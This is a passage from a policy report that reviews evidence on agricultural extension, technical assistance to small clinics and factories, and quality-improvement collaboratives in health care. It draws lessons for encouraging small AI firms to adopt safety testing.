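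The method benefited the farmers who used it. Trained farmers' maize yields were 13% higher than those of comparable untrained farmers, although fewer than a third of the trained farmers had dug any pits. Even so, in 45% of the villages where advisers had chosen whom to train, nobody else had adopted the method after three years. The chance that at least one other person adopted it was 56% higher in villages where the trained pair suited complex contagion.

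In the second season, adoption among the other farmers was 3.8% in the villages where advisers chose, and 3.6 percentage points higher in both groups of villages where the researchers had used the network maps. These figures come from *Making Networks Work for Policy*, a summary by IPA, the non-profit that carried out the fieldwork.

Complex contagion does not explain why the pair chosen for simple contagion did equally well that season. The better evidence for it comes from individual farmers. Those who knew both trained farmers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to say they could plant in pits than those who knew neither, and knowing both helped more than knowing one. In the second season, farmers who knew both were also 3.9 points more likely to adopt than those who knew neither, and farmers who knew one were 1.2 points more likely, but the difference between knowing both and knowing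 one could be due to chance. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that people learn a new method from several contacts, and weaker evidence that they need several before they adopt it.

Mapping a network is expensive because researchers have to interview most of a village. Using the distance between households as a shortcut worked less well. Households with many close neighbours tend to have small plots, so the farmers chosen this way were poorer and less well connected.

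### When the neighbours do not follow

*Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) tested whether better training for contact farmers in Mozambique would help their neighbours. Every village in the trial already had contact farmers, who normally learned new methods from the local adviser. In some villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course. Many more of them then adopted the new technique, but this had little effect on other farmers.

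The same thing could happen if a public programme trained one enthusiastic programmer at each of several AI firms. Those firms might test their products better, while the rest of the industry kept its existing practices. The programme could still be worthwhile, but it would cost much more per firm reached than if each trained firm influenced five others.

*Seeing is Believing?*, a preliminary report from a demonstration-plot experiment in Mozambique, found that the programme had little effect overall, but that women adopted 10% more of the recommended techniques where their village had a female contact farmer. This fits the finding from Malawi that farmers are persuaded by people like themselves, although the women may simply have had more chance to talk to a female contact farmer.

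Sometimes farmers adopt a neighbour's practice only if they see the work as well as the result. J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023), a review of 41 randomised evaluations, describes a trial in western Kenya in which some farmers tested fertiliser and seed on plots on their own land. Their friends and neighbours used more fertiliser only if the farmer invited them to watch the planting, fertilising and harvest. Those invited increased their use as much as the farmers with the test plots did.

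Farmer field schools build on the same idea. A group of farmers meets regularly through a growing season, often on a shared plot, to observe the crop, try different treatments and discuss the results. *Communicating with Farmers through Social Networks* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2013) cites a 2011 synthesis by Hugh Waddington and colleagues, which concluded that the schools did not raise productivity. The team's full systematic review, published in 2014, was more favourable. It found that farmers who took part in small pilots had better yields and incomes, but that large national programmes did not repeat this success and that participants' neighbours learned little. The schools teach farmers to judge for themselves what their crop needs, which is harder to pass on to a neighbour than advice about when to plant.

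The same is probably true of red teaming. A programmer can send a friend a list of attacks in a minute, but teaching the friend to find weaknesses in a new product takes longer.

### Advice that does not pay the farmer

Farmers sometimes reject advice for good reasons. According to the J-PAL review, Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended the amount of fertiliser that would produce the largest harvest, which was considerably more than the amount that would earn a farmer the most. Beyond a certain point, the extra maize is worth less than the extra fertiliser costs. In Bali, a local organisation advised seaweed farmers to change how much they planted and how far apart. The change would have increased their harvest but reduced their profits, and the farmers kept their existing methods.

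Only 12 of the 41 evaluations found higher yields or profits, although many found that farmers had learned something or changed what they did. In one Ugandan programme, dairy farmers adopted better feeding practices and got more milk, but their profits did not rise meaningfully. Measuring a small farm's profit is difficult, so the evaluations may have missed some gains. The review recommends extension alone mainly for practices that are both profitable and unfamiliar to farmers.

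When a practice meets both conditions, training can work very well. Aker and Jack (2023) tested ways of promoting a technique for restoring degraded land in Niger in *Harvesting the Rain*. Training raised the share of farmers who adopted the technique by more than 90 percentage points, and there was little sign that a lack of cash or credit had been holding them back. The increase was far larger than any in the Malawi trials, so a typical programme is unlikely to match it.

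Farmers also drop practices when the results disappoint them. In the 200-village trial, advisers taught the same trained farmers to leave crop residue on their fields as mulch. The share who did so fell from 46% to 26% within a year, while the share using pit planting stayed just under a third.

Payments can help spread a practice that does not pay for itself. In Burkina Faso, Adjognon, Nguyen Huy and colleagues trained some farmers and asked them to teach others in their networks (*Incentivizing Social Learning for the Diffusion of Sustainable Agriculture*). Information spread better when the researchers offered payments that depended on adoption. In an Indian trial from the J-PAL review, researchers gave farm-supply shopkeepers kits and information about a new flood-tolerant rice. Adoption among farmers rose by 56%, partly because the shopkeepers expected to sell more seed. This approach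 suits products better than habits, since a shopkeeper has no commercial reason to promote a practice that requires no purchase.

### From farms to AI firms

Pit planting leaves pits and taller maize that neighbouring farmers can see, whereas a software firm that has avoided an accident has no similarly visible result to show other firms.

The formula for farmers' beliefs shows roughly how much harder this makes learning. Suppose a founder thinks it equally likely that red teaming cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%, as in the earlier example, or that it does nothing. To become 77% sure that it works, as the farmer did, the founder would need a year of reports from 59 firms that red team, none of which had a serious incident.

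A fault that red teaming has uncovered is much easier to show. If an adviser gets the appointment firm's assistant to read out another patient's booking in front of the firm's programmers, they can see within an hour what red teaming is for. This is the closest equivalent to a strip of new wheat in a farmer's own field. The Kenyan test plots suggest that other firms should watch the demonstration, because hearing about it afterwards may not persuade them.

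Competition makes it difficult for small AI firms to learn from each other as farmers do. In Malawi most families eat much of the maize they grow, so a farmer loses little when the neighbours have a better harvest. But two suppliers of AI appointment assistants compete for contracts with the same clinics, so the firm whose experience would be most useful to the other also has the most reason to keep its faults secret. An adviser who works with both can pass on a lesson without naming its source, though the firm then hears it from an official rather than a peer. Firms that make similar products for different countries could speak more freely.

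A messenger from a different part of the industry would be easier to recruit, but less convincing. A maker of talking toys may have tested its product thoroughly without learning anything about double bookings. If its report is only 60% likely to be right about a clinic's assistant, the founder in the example needs three such reports that agree. Kenya's advisers failed when they gave every farmer the same messages, even though most of the farmers grew the same crop, so advisers to AI firms will need to group their clients carefully. Grouping them by what their products can do would probably work better than grouping them by industry. An assistant that edits a clinic's calendar has more in common with one that edits a garage's calendar than with a chatbot that explains a diagnosis.

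Rewards for messengers also carry over imperfectly. In Malawi, trained inspectors could see whether a farmer had dug pits by walking through the field. If a programme paid engineers for every firm they persuaded to red team, and relied on the firms' own reports, some firms would report red teaming they had done in name only, so somebody would have to check the work. The reward would also have to be larger, because an engineer's time is worth far more than a package of seeds. The general lesson that unpaid volunteers may not even learn the material probably still holds.

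Red teaming, which would cost the appointment firm more than it saves, resembles the Balinese seaweed advice. An honest adviser would tell the firm to start with practices that cost little, such as restricting what the assistant can open. For expensive practices, a programme could bear some of the cost, following the people of Terrell, who promised to cover any loss Porter made. AI firms may need actual money rather than a guarantee, because they pay for red teaming whether or not it prevents anything.

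AI firms are in some ways easier to advise than farmers. They are all online, so an adviser can reach them without travelling, and their staff can read a technical warning. The J-PAL review reports that text messages reminding sugarcane farmers in Kenya of tasks at the right time raised yields by 8% in one season, though not in the next. In India, text messages about the flood-tolerant rice did not change what farmers knew or planted. A message could remind the appointment firm to repeat its tests when the lab updates the model, but it would probably not teach anyone how to test.

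Anderson and Feder note that extension achieves most soon after a new technology appears, when the gap between what researchers and farmers know is widest, and less as the knowledge spreads. In AI that gap keeps reopening, so advisers will stay useful for longer than they did in Kenya, where they ran out of new things to teach. But an adviser who has not spoken to researchers for a year may be recommending tests for discontinued products. Advisers would need the close link with research that American county agents have, and much of the relevant research happens inside companies that decide what to share.

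Clinics that use an AI assistant are more like farms than the firm that built the assistant is. They are numerous and do similar work, and a clinic in one town loses nothing if a clinic in another handles its messages better. A receptionist who keeps a weekly list of wrong bookings can show it to a receptionist at another clinic, who will recognise the problem at once and may use the same assistant.

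## Technical assistance for small clinics, factories and workplaces

Receptionists who compare notes may spot the same faults, but somebody still has to change how each clinic works. Governments have often paid for technical assistance, in which an expert helps one small organisation put a practice in place. The expert usually spends longer with each client than a farm adviser does, and deals with its staff, software and daily routines.

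### The Regional Extension Centers

In 2007 fewer than 4% of US office-based physicians had a fully functional electronic health record system, which could, for example, send prescriptions to a pharmacy. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered physicians who adopted one up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare or $63,750 over six from Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes. The act also paid for regional centres to advise them. American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016) describes how a federal office modelled the centres on the farm extension service and in 2010 chose 60 local organisations to run them.

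Each centre received $500,000 to $750,000 a year for two years, plus up to $5,000 for each doctor or other clinician it helped. It earned the $5,000 in stages, when the clinician enrolled, adopted a record system and reached "meaningful use", a federal standard for how a practice uses its records. In 2012 the standard had 15 compulsory requirements, such as keeping a list of each patient's allergies, and clinicians also had to meet five of ten optional ones.

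The programme cost more than $700 million. Jones, Wanis and colleagues report that by June 2013 the centres had recruited almost 134,000 primary care providers, 44% of the country's total. That is about $5,200 per provider, or about $21,000 for a practice with four providers.

Advisers helped practices choose a product, reorganise their work, train staff and protect patients' privacy. Most contacted their clients at least every two weeks, often in person. One adviser called the method "general pressure relentlessly applied". Some advisers took staff through every step, while others gave them guides to follow on their own.

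No adviser could know every record system, so many centres brought together practices that had bought the same one. The centres had less success with suppliers, some of whom sold poor software or ignored the advisers' attempts to work with them. The American Institutes for Research found no reliable solution to this. An adviser to the appointment firm would have the same difficulty if a fault was in the lab's model.

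### Why the gap in adoption is not the effect

The American Institutes for Research surveyed physicians in 2014. Among those who had not adopted a system before 2010 or before enrolling, 89% of participants had all or part of one, compared with 58% of non-participants. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, treat this gap as proof that payments alone could not get every practice to adopt a system, and that small practices also needed professional help.

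But physicians chose whether to enrol. Doctors who had already decided to buy a system had good reason to accept free help with it, while those who disliked computers would probably have refused both. Participants would then have adopted systems more often even if the advisers had been useless. The centres also earned money each time a provider reached the next stage, which gave them a reason to recruit practices that were close to adopting.

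The groups in the evaluation appear to have differed from the start. Among participants, 35% had acquired their systems in 2009 or earlier, compared with 21% of non-participants. The centres did not exist in 2009, so they cannot have caused that difference.

American Institutes for Research tried to correct for self-selection by comparing participants with similar non-participants. The gap remained after it adjusted for factors such as practice type and the share of patients on public insurance. It then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the result only by affecting whether people join a programme. The factor was the amount of medical teaching in a doctor's county, measured by the number of teaching physicians and the number of hospitals linked to medical schools. Using this method, it estimated that participants' odds of adopting were about ten times those of non-participants,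 with a margin of error from 4.5 to 23 times.

That estimate is reliable only if medical teaching affects adoption solely through the centres. Teaching hospitals may well encourage neighbouring practices to go electronic without the centres' involvement. The centres probably increased adoption, but nobody knows by how much.

Adoption was also meant to improve care. More participants than non-participants routinely used six features of their systems, but non-participants were more likely to say that the records helped them deliver better care. The evaluators suggest that some participants had felt compelled to adopt.

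### Eight visits and nine months

New York City's health department began helping small practices before the national programme started. Its Primary Care Information Project gave subsidised record systems and on-site help to 3,300 physicians at 600 practices in poorer neighbourhoods. Andrew Ryan and colleagues used insurance claims to test whether patients got better care. *Bringing High Performing Systems to Small Practices* (Parsons, Shih and colleagues, 2013) reports that the study compared these physicians with similar ones elsewhere in New York State, before the new systems arrived and for up to two years afterwards.

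Medical Xpress' *Electronic health records with technical assistance can improve patient care* (2013) reports that practices significantly improved care only after at least nine months with electronic health records and eight or more visits from an adviser. Those practices did better on measures such as breast cancer screening and eye examinations for patients with diabetes. Practices with little or no help showed no significant gain even after two years.

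Nobody assigned the number of visits at random, so eight is not a proven threshold. A practice that has an eighth visit may have keener staff than one that stops after two. The finding does fit what Shih, Bishop and colleagues (2013) reported in *Electronic health records and technical assistance to improve quality of primary care*. They interviewed 17 physicians in the project, most of whom wanted help to continue for months or years after they had adopted the system.

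Better evidence comes from trials of practice facilitation, in which a trained outsider visits a medical practice to help it follow clinical guidelines. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Practice Facilitation Within Primary Care Settings*, by Baskerville, Liddy and Hogg, combined 23 controlled trials covering 1,398 practices. Facilitation multiplied the odds of following a guideline by 2.76. If 30% of practices would have followed a guideline without help, facilitation would raise the share to 54%.

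The effect was larger in trials with more hours of contact, in those with fewer practices per facilitator, and in those where facilitators adapted their help to the practice. The number of months the help lasted made no difference, which suggests that an adviser cannot make up for short or rare visits by spreading them over a longer period. The trials also differed in other ways, which could explain some of these patterns. Baskerville and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with small trials that had disappointing results apparently missing from the literature, so 2.76 is probably too high.

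### EvidenceNOW

EvidenceNOW used facilitation on a much larger scale. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality paid seven regional groups in 12 states to help small practices prevent heart disease. According to *Effective Facilitator Strategies for Supporting Primary Care Practice Change*, 162 facilitators worked with 1,630 practices, about ten each. Practices also got other help, such as reports on their performance and meetings with other practices, and the mix varied by region.

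The national evaluators had usable data from 1,278 practices. They measured the share of eligible patients who received the recommended care, and compared each practice's second year in the programme with the months just before it started. They also compared these practices with up to 688 others outside the programme.

| Measure | Share before the programme | Change by the second year (percentage points) | Change relative to outside practices (percentage points) |
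|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin for patients who need it | 64.9% | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| Blood pressure under control | 63.6% | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Statins for patients at risk | 61.5% | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| Smoking screening and advice | 62.0% | +7.3 | +8.3 |

Only the result for smoking was statistically significant in both comparisons, and both have weaknesses. The share of eligible patients with recorded smoking screening and advice was already rising before the programme began, and when the evaluators allowed for that trend in the before-and-after comparison, the estimated effect turned negative. The outside practices were a poor match, since their share was only 12.6% at the start. The programme may well have helped, but by much less than the earlier trials suggest.

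The New York part of EvidenceNOW had a stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned practices to one of four starting dates, three months apart, so they could compare practices still waiting for help with those already getting it. *A practice facilitation-guided intervention in primary care settings* (Gold, Siman and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 94% of practices got all 13 visits planned for the year and every practice got at least ten, but only the smoking measures improved.

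The facilitators had delivered almost everything planned, so poor attendance does not explain the result. Gold and colleagues point out that some practices already did well on the other measures, and that most earlier trials had tried to change one thing at a time. In this trial, a practice, often with a single doctor, had to change four things. Likewise, if an adviser gave the appointment firm all six tasks on its list at once, the firm might do few of them well.

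The first year cost about $9 million for 261 practices, or $35,000 each. Programme staff, including 16 facilitators, accounted for about $1.9 million. The other $7.1 million or so was the time of the practices' own doctors and staff, much of it spent on the recommended work itself, such as daily team meetings and contacting high-risk patients. Gold and colleagues conclude that small practices could not have afforded the service on their own.

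### What small factories do with free advice

Factories can compare the cost of advice with the savings more easily than clinics can. Since 1976 the US Department of Energy's Industrial Assessment Centers have sent university teams to small and medium-sized manufacturers to look for ways to save energy, at no charge. After a visit of about a day, the team writes a report giving the cost and expected yearly saving of each project it recommends.

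In *Information programs for technology adoption*, Anderson and Newell (2004) found that factories carried out about half of the recommended projects and favoured cheap ones that paid for themselves quickly. The economists compared projects within the same factory, so differences between managers could not explain why some went ahead and others did not.

A project's payback time is its cost divided by what it saves in a year. A $10,000 project that saves $8,000 a year pays for itself in 15 months. In the working-paper version of the study, Anderson and Newell (2002) estimated that most factories would reject projects with a longer payback than that. A 15-month payback is a return of 80% a year, far more than the interest on a bank loan, so the factories turned down many projects that would have made them money.

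The appointment firm's $25,000 round of red teaming would save it an expected $8,000 a year, so the payback time is more than three years. The tests would be out of date long before then. Limiting the assistant's permissions looks much better. Suppose it takes a programmer one day, at a cost of $600, and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by a quarter of a percentage point. The firm would save an expected $1,000 a year and recover the cost in about seven months.

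Factories also responded 40% more strongly to a project's initial cost than to its yearly savings. Anderson and Newell conclude that subsidies may promote energy-saving equipment better than higher energy prices. The centres' programme later added such a subsidy. *Implementation Grant Funding Opportunity Open*, a notice from the Industrial Assessment Centers, offered manufacturers assessed between 2018 and 2024 up to half the cost of a recommended project, with a limit of $300,000. If small AI firms respond to costs and savings as small factories do, a grant towards testing might achieve more than an equal increase in the damages they expect to pay.

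The share of recommendations adopted does not measure the effect of the audits. Every factory in the analysis had been audited, so the analysis cannot show how many projects the managers would have carried out without an audit.

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership offers broader help. Its centres, in every state, have advised small and medium-sized manufacturers since 1988 on matters such as training, certification and new technology. In a 1999 evaluation, the economist Ronald Jarmin linked the client lists of eight manufacturing extension centres to census records. He found that between 1987 and 1992, output per worker grew by 3.4% to 16% more at client factories than at others, depending on the statistical method. He tried to correct for the fact that the client factories had chosen to ask for help.

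The programme's funding is insecure despite a favourable evaluation. In April 2025 the federal government withheld money from some centres and then reversed the decision. Manufacturing Dive reported that the centre in Iowa would receive six months of funding while officials decided what to do. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress' Allocation* later described a plan to end the $212 million annual programme in 2026. Some centres had not received payments due in July and October and were laying off staff.

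The programme's supporters in Congress have responded with legislation. One House bill would require the Department of Commerce to keep the programme running as long as Congress funds it, according to a July 2026 summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026). The bill would also give the department 30 days to start looking for a new operator after it cancels a centre's contract.

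The Regional Extension Centers had a similar problem when their grants ran out. Only 22 had found money to continue, most practices were unwilling or unable to pay for advice, and experienced advisers were leaving for hospitals and software suppliers. A programme for AI firms could lose its advisers even faster, since AI companies would be trying to hire the same people.

### Confidential advice on workplace safety

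A firm that asks for safety advice has to admit that something may be wrong. The US On-Site Consultation Program, funded largely by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), is meant to make that admission less risky. A small or medium-sized business can ask for a consultant from a state agency or university to look for hazards in its workplace and explain how to remove them. The visit is free and confidential, and the consultant cannot issue fines.

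In return, the employer must commit to correcting any serious hazard by an agreed date. The consultant does not normally report findings to OSHA's inspectors, but can do so if the employer refuses to correct a serious hazard. Without that exception, a consultant might have to leave workers using a machine that is likely to injure them.

There is little good evidence that consultation lowers injuries. In a 2003 study of workers' compensation claims in Washington State, James Baggs, Barbara Silverstein and Michael Foley could not show a link between consultation visits and falling claims, but they did find one for enforcement inspections. A later study of randomly chosen inspections in California also found fewer injuries.

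Employers choose whether to request a consultation, which could bias estimates of its effect in either direction. Those who volunteer for a visit may already care more about safety and have few injuries left to prevent. Others call a consultant after an unusually bad year, and their injuries would probably have fallen the next year without any help. Confidentiality gives firms a reason to ask for advice, but it is not clear that the advice makes their workplaces safer.

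### What each programme costs

The table's costs for three of the programmes are rough estimates from total budgets. The Industrial Assessment Centers' figure is based on a 2021 award of $60 million over five years to 32 universities and an assumed 20 assessments per university each year. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership's centres deal with more than 30,000 firms a year, some only briefly. The consultation programme cost roughly $60 million a year in the early 2020s and made more than 20,000 visits a year.

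| Programme | Depth of help | Cost per organisation | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Extension Centers | Contact about every two weeks, for as long as needed | $5,200 per provider | 89% adoption against 58%, but participants chose to enrol |
| EvidenceNOW in New York | 13 visits in a year | $35,000, including $27,000 of the practice's own staff time | Better smoking measures, no detected effect on the other three |
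| Industrial Assessment Centers | One visit and a written report | About $19,000, which also pays for training students | Factories carry out about half the recommendations, with no comparison group |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | From a brief contact to a long project | About $7,000 in federal money, plus local funds and fees | 3.4% to 16% more growth in output per worker |
| On-Site Consultation Program | A visit, a report and a check on serious hazards | About $3,000 per visit | No clear fall in injury claims |

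The New York programme looks the most expensive mainly because Gold and colleagues counted the clients' own time. Without that time, the programme cost about $7,400 per practice, close to the figure for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. A fair comparison would add clients' time to every row.

Advice for AI firms would cost more because the advisers would be more expensive to employ. A New York facilitator cost about $80,000 a year with benefits and worked with about 16 practices. If an experienced AI tester cost $240,000 a year and had the same number of clients, the programme would pay $15,000 per firm. The appointment firm would also have to take its programmers off other work to help the adviser and fix any problems found.

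### When the right practice is still unsettled

Most of these advisers knew what they wanted their clients to do. Doctors agree on which patients need their blood pressure lowered, and a university team can calculate how much heat escapes from an uninsulated pipe. The Regional Extension Centers had a federal list of certified products and a written standard for using them. An adviser to the appointment firm would have no similar list of tests to show that an assistant is safe for patients.

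Some Regional Extension Centers began recruiting medical practices before the government had published the final rules for its payments, and took federal officials to meetings so that advisers would not give wrong answers. Many later gave one employee the job of tracking the rules and explaining changes to colleagues. In AI, someone would need to do the same for new attacks and new models.

An adviser can separate firm recommendations, such as limiting an AI assistant's permissions, from open questions, such as how many mishandled messages about symptoms a clinic should tolerate. For a question like that, the adviser can help the firm and the clinic choose a limit, write down their reasons and revise the limit when they have more evidence.

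Local conditions make a fixed checklist even less suitable. Gulamali and colleagues cite research on an AI tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adapted the tool to their own routines. Deaths from sepsis fell in one setting, but the tool was ineffective in another. Gulamali and colleagues therefore want regional experts to help poorly equipped hospitals test AI locally, much as the Health AI Partnership has begun to do, before regulators require such tests. If the requirement comes first, they argue, these hospitals will be unable to use AI at all.

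That is a good reason to fund the help early but a weaker reason to delay the rules, because a hospital that cannot tell whether a sepsis tool works may be right not to use it yet.

Paying advisers by results is also harder when safety practices are unsettled. The Regional Extension Centers earned money when a provider reached meaningful use, which officials could verify from records. A payment for each AI firm that "completes safety testing" would reward advisers for choosing quick, easy tests. Paying clients for results can also distort their work. In a trial with about 140 of the small New York practices, Parsons and colleagues' project offered a randomly chosen half money for improving on certain measures of heart-disease care. The payments were associated with a gain of about 10 percentage points on the rewarded measures after 18 months, but also a fall of about 8 points on unrewarded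 ones after a year.

Confidentiality would also need some adjustment. Workplace consultants seldom find a hazard that is new to science, so little knowledge is lost when their findings stay private, but an AI adviser might discover an attack that works on hundreds of products. The programme could keep each client's identity secret but require advisers to report new faults to the labs and warn other clients. It could also borrow OSHA's exception to confidentiality for firms that refuse to fix a serious danger.

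Because nobody yet knows how much advice would help AI firms, an early programme should be an experiment. It could copy the New York trial by accepting more firms than it can serve at once and drawing lots for the starting dates. Every three months, testers who did not know which firms had already received help would try the same kinds of attack on all the products. Serious incidents are too rare to compare, but within a year or so evaluators could tell from the number of successful attacks whether the visits were making the products harder to break.

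## Quality-improvement collaboratives in health care

In a quality-improvement collaborative, teams from several organisations work on one problem for a limited time, measure their results and learn from each other. Advisers can also carry lessons between small clinics, but their clients seldom meet. Hospitals have used collaboratives since the late 1980s. *Improvement collaboratives in health care* (De Silva, 2014) brings together 232 studies of them, most of which report success. Far fewer studies have a good control group, and their results are less encouraging.

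### The Breakthrough Series

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, developed the best-known type of quality-improvement collaborative, the Breakthrough Series, in 1995. The series is based on the premise that research has already shown how to treat many patients better, but hospitals have not yet applied much of that research. A series takes 6 to 15 months.

1. The organisers choose one topic, such as foot care for people with diabetes, in which some clinics do much better than others or most fall short of known good practice.

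2. A panel of experts, some in the medical subject and some in improvement methods, turns the evidence into a short set of recommended changes.

3. Hospitals or clinics volunteer teams, usually with a mix of professions. *Scaling up Quality Improvement for Surgical Teams (QIST)* gives a range of 12 to 160 teams. Each typically sends three members to the meetings, while other colleagues help with the work at home.

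4. At the first meeting, or learning session, the experts explain the changes and each team sets itself a target that it can measure. The teams come back for later sessions, often two more, to report what worked and what failed.

5. Between sessions, the teams try out changes in their own workplaces, and coaches help by telephone, email or visit.

6. Every month each team reports the same few measures, and the organisers show it how its results compare with the others'.

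The teams test their ideas in small experiments called plan-do-study-act cycles. Suppose a nurse suspects that doctors skip foot examinations because patients keep their shoes on. She plans to ask one doctor's diabetic patients to take off their shoes and socks before the doctor comes in, and she predicts that the doctor will examine most of their feet. The test will last one day, so the clinic will lose only a day if the idea fails. She runs the test, studies the result, and finds that the doctor examined the feet of eight patients out of ten instead of the usual four. She acts on the result by trying the idea with two more doctors the following week.

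A collaborative is supposed to speed this up, because other clinics can copy the nurse's idea and no team wants to rank last in the monthly comparison. In return, each clinic has to spare staff for meetings, data collection and experiments, often for a year or more.

### Good results from weak studies

*Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives* (Schouten, Hulscher and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 72 papers, 60 of which had no control group. Fifty-three of those 60 reported improvements, some as large as 80%. But most relied on the teams' own figures, and successful teams were probably more likely to write up their work.

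Only nine studies used a controlled design. Seven of them found an improvement on at least some measures, which Schouten and colleagues call moderate positive results. In one randomised trial, 54.7% of premature babies at participating hospitals received surfactant, a substance that helps keep their lungs open, in the delivery room, compared with 18.2% at other hospitals. However, deaths, collapsed lungs and 20 of 23 other measures of care did not change significantly.

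The two remaining studies found no significant effect. One was a randomised trial on children's asthma. In the other, published in 2004, Bruce Landon and colleagues followed 9,986 patients with HIV. Clinics that had taken part in a Breakthrough Series did not improve significantly more than other clinics at controlling the virus, providing screening and preventive treatment, or giving patients access to care.

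De Silva's figures show a similar difference between strong and weak designs.

| What the studies measured | Trials and reviews that found a benefit | Other studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| How staff provided care | 1 of 3 | 72% of 136 |
| Patients' health | 1 of 5 | 77% of 43 |

In one of the trials that showed no benefit, 44 US hospitals volunteered for help with giving patients antibiotics at the right time before surgery. Each received a report comparing its performance with the others'. Half then joined a nine-month collaborative with two meetings and monthly calls, but did no better than the rest. The report alone may have prompted motivated hospitals in both groups to improve, or the collaborative may not have been intensive enough to make a difference.

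A later review by Wells and colleagues looks more favourable. According to NIHR, which funds health research in the UK, 53 of the review's 64 studies (83%) found an improvement on at least one main measure, and 73% found one on at least half of their main measures. But the reviewers started with 220 studies and excluded the rest because their designs were too weak. Among the remaining 64, randomised trials found an improvement less often (60%) than studies that followed a trend over time, mostly without a control group (90%). The reviewers also thought disappointing results had probably gone unpublished.

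Improvement on "at least one measure" is an easy test to pass. If a study checks five unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level, a programme that has no effect still has about a 12% chance of appearing to improve at least one.

*The effectiveness of the quality improvement collaborative strategy* (Garcia-Elorrio, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 studies from poorer countries, mostly in Africa. Collaboratives on their own typically changed patients' health by less than two percentage points. When organisers added training, health workers' performance improved by more than 50 points in the typical study. The evidence was mostly of low or very low quality, so the size of that gain is doubtful. A benefit from training makes sense, though, because teams can't learn from each other a skill that none of them has. *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives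 lead to better outcomes?* (Zamboni, Baker and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants in Tanzania valued visits from mentors more than the learning sessions.

Nobody knows which parts of a collaborative are necessary. In 2013 Erum Nadeem and colleagues reviewed 20 controlled studies and identified 14 common components, such as meetings, telephone calls, data reports and training in improvement methods. The average collaborative used six or seven of them. Most papers described the components too vaguely for the reviewers to connect any of them with better care. In 2023 McGowan, Martin and colleagues still considered it unclear what a good collaborative looks like (*What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?*).

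### Bloodstream infections in Michigan

The most famous collaborative dealt with central venous catheters, narrow tubes that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood through them, and many intensive-care staff regarded the resulting infections as an unavoidable part of the job. The Michigan Keystone project promoted five precautions:

- wash your hands
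- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine
- use full sterile clothing and drapes
- insert the catheter below the collarbone if possible
- remove it as soon as the patient no longer needs it.

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) describes how the project worked. Forty intensive-care units answered an invitation in the state hospital association's newsletter, and others asked to join as word spread. Eventually 103 units, which held 85% of the state's intensive-care beds, took part. A senior executive at each hospital signed a letter of commitment, and a team leader, usually a nurse manager, spent about a tenth of their working time on the project.

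The units began with weekly telephone coaching, then attended a two-day residential workshop after five months. From then on they submitted infection figures every month, joined monthly calls and met every six months, sometimes with as many as 500 people attending. Each unit could compare its infection rate with the others', but could not see which hospital had which rate.

The units' average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use before the project to 2.3 after three months and 1.4 after 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* reports that the improvement lasted through another 18 months of follow-up, in which 90 of the original units took part.

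The project had no control group, and the hospitals reported their own infections. Later studies made its success more credible. One found that deaths in hospital fell more at 95 participating hospitals than at 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. More convincingly, a randomised trial outside Michigan found that hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than control hospitals.

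### Matching Michigan

From 2009 to 2011, the English health service tried to repeat this success with a programme called Matching Michigan. More than 200 intensive-care units joined in four successive groups. The first group's adult units started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days. By the end, the rate across all the adult units was 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's.

Because the groups started at different times, the evaluators could also look at the units still waiting, where infections were falling at the same rate. Each new group started at roughly the level the previous group had reached after training, and its infections did not fall any faster once it had been trained. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care were also falling, although the programme did nothing about those. A simple before-and-after study would have credited the programme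 with a 60% fall in infections.

Researchers call a change that would have happened anyway a background or secular trend. In England, such a trend had many possible causes. The government had promoted much the same precautions since 2007, and hospitals had been under pressure for years to reduce other infections.

However, the comparison may understate the benefit, because the programme's advice was on a public website and waiting units could have copied it or made a special effort before their turn came. The evaluation found no clear extra effect, but it did not rule one out.

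A background trend may also explain part of Michigan's fall from 7.7 to 1.4. Most of the fall happened within three months, which is fast for a general trend, and the later randomised trial suggests that the programme itself had some effect. Nobody knows how much of the fall the programme caused.

### More than a checklist

Popular accounts often credited Michigan's success to a simple checklist of the five precautions. Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that this is a myth. In their view, hospitals joined because staying out came to look bad, and the calls and workshops then made the staff a community who did not want to let each other down. Speakers told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Her story, and figures showing that some units had far fewer infections than others, made it hard to keep treating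 infections as inevitable.

This account is plausible, but it does not come from a test. Three social scientists developed it afterwards with two of the project's leaders, and no researcher had observed the units during the project.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) draws on about 910 hours that researchers spent in 19 English intensive-care units, 17 of which took part in the Matching Michigan programme. Staff in one participating unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five it had strengthened efforts already under way, and in the other 11 it had made little difference.

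The transformed unit had not known how high its infection rate was until it began counting infections. A determined young consultant (a senior doctor) then asked experienced nurses to watch every catheter insertion and interrupt if anyone broke the rules. The nurses watched consultants too, so that junior doctors could see the rules applied to everybody.

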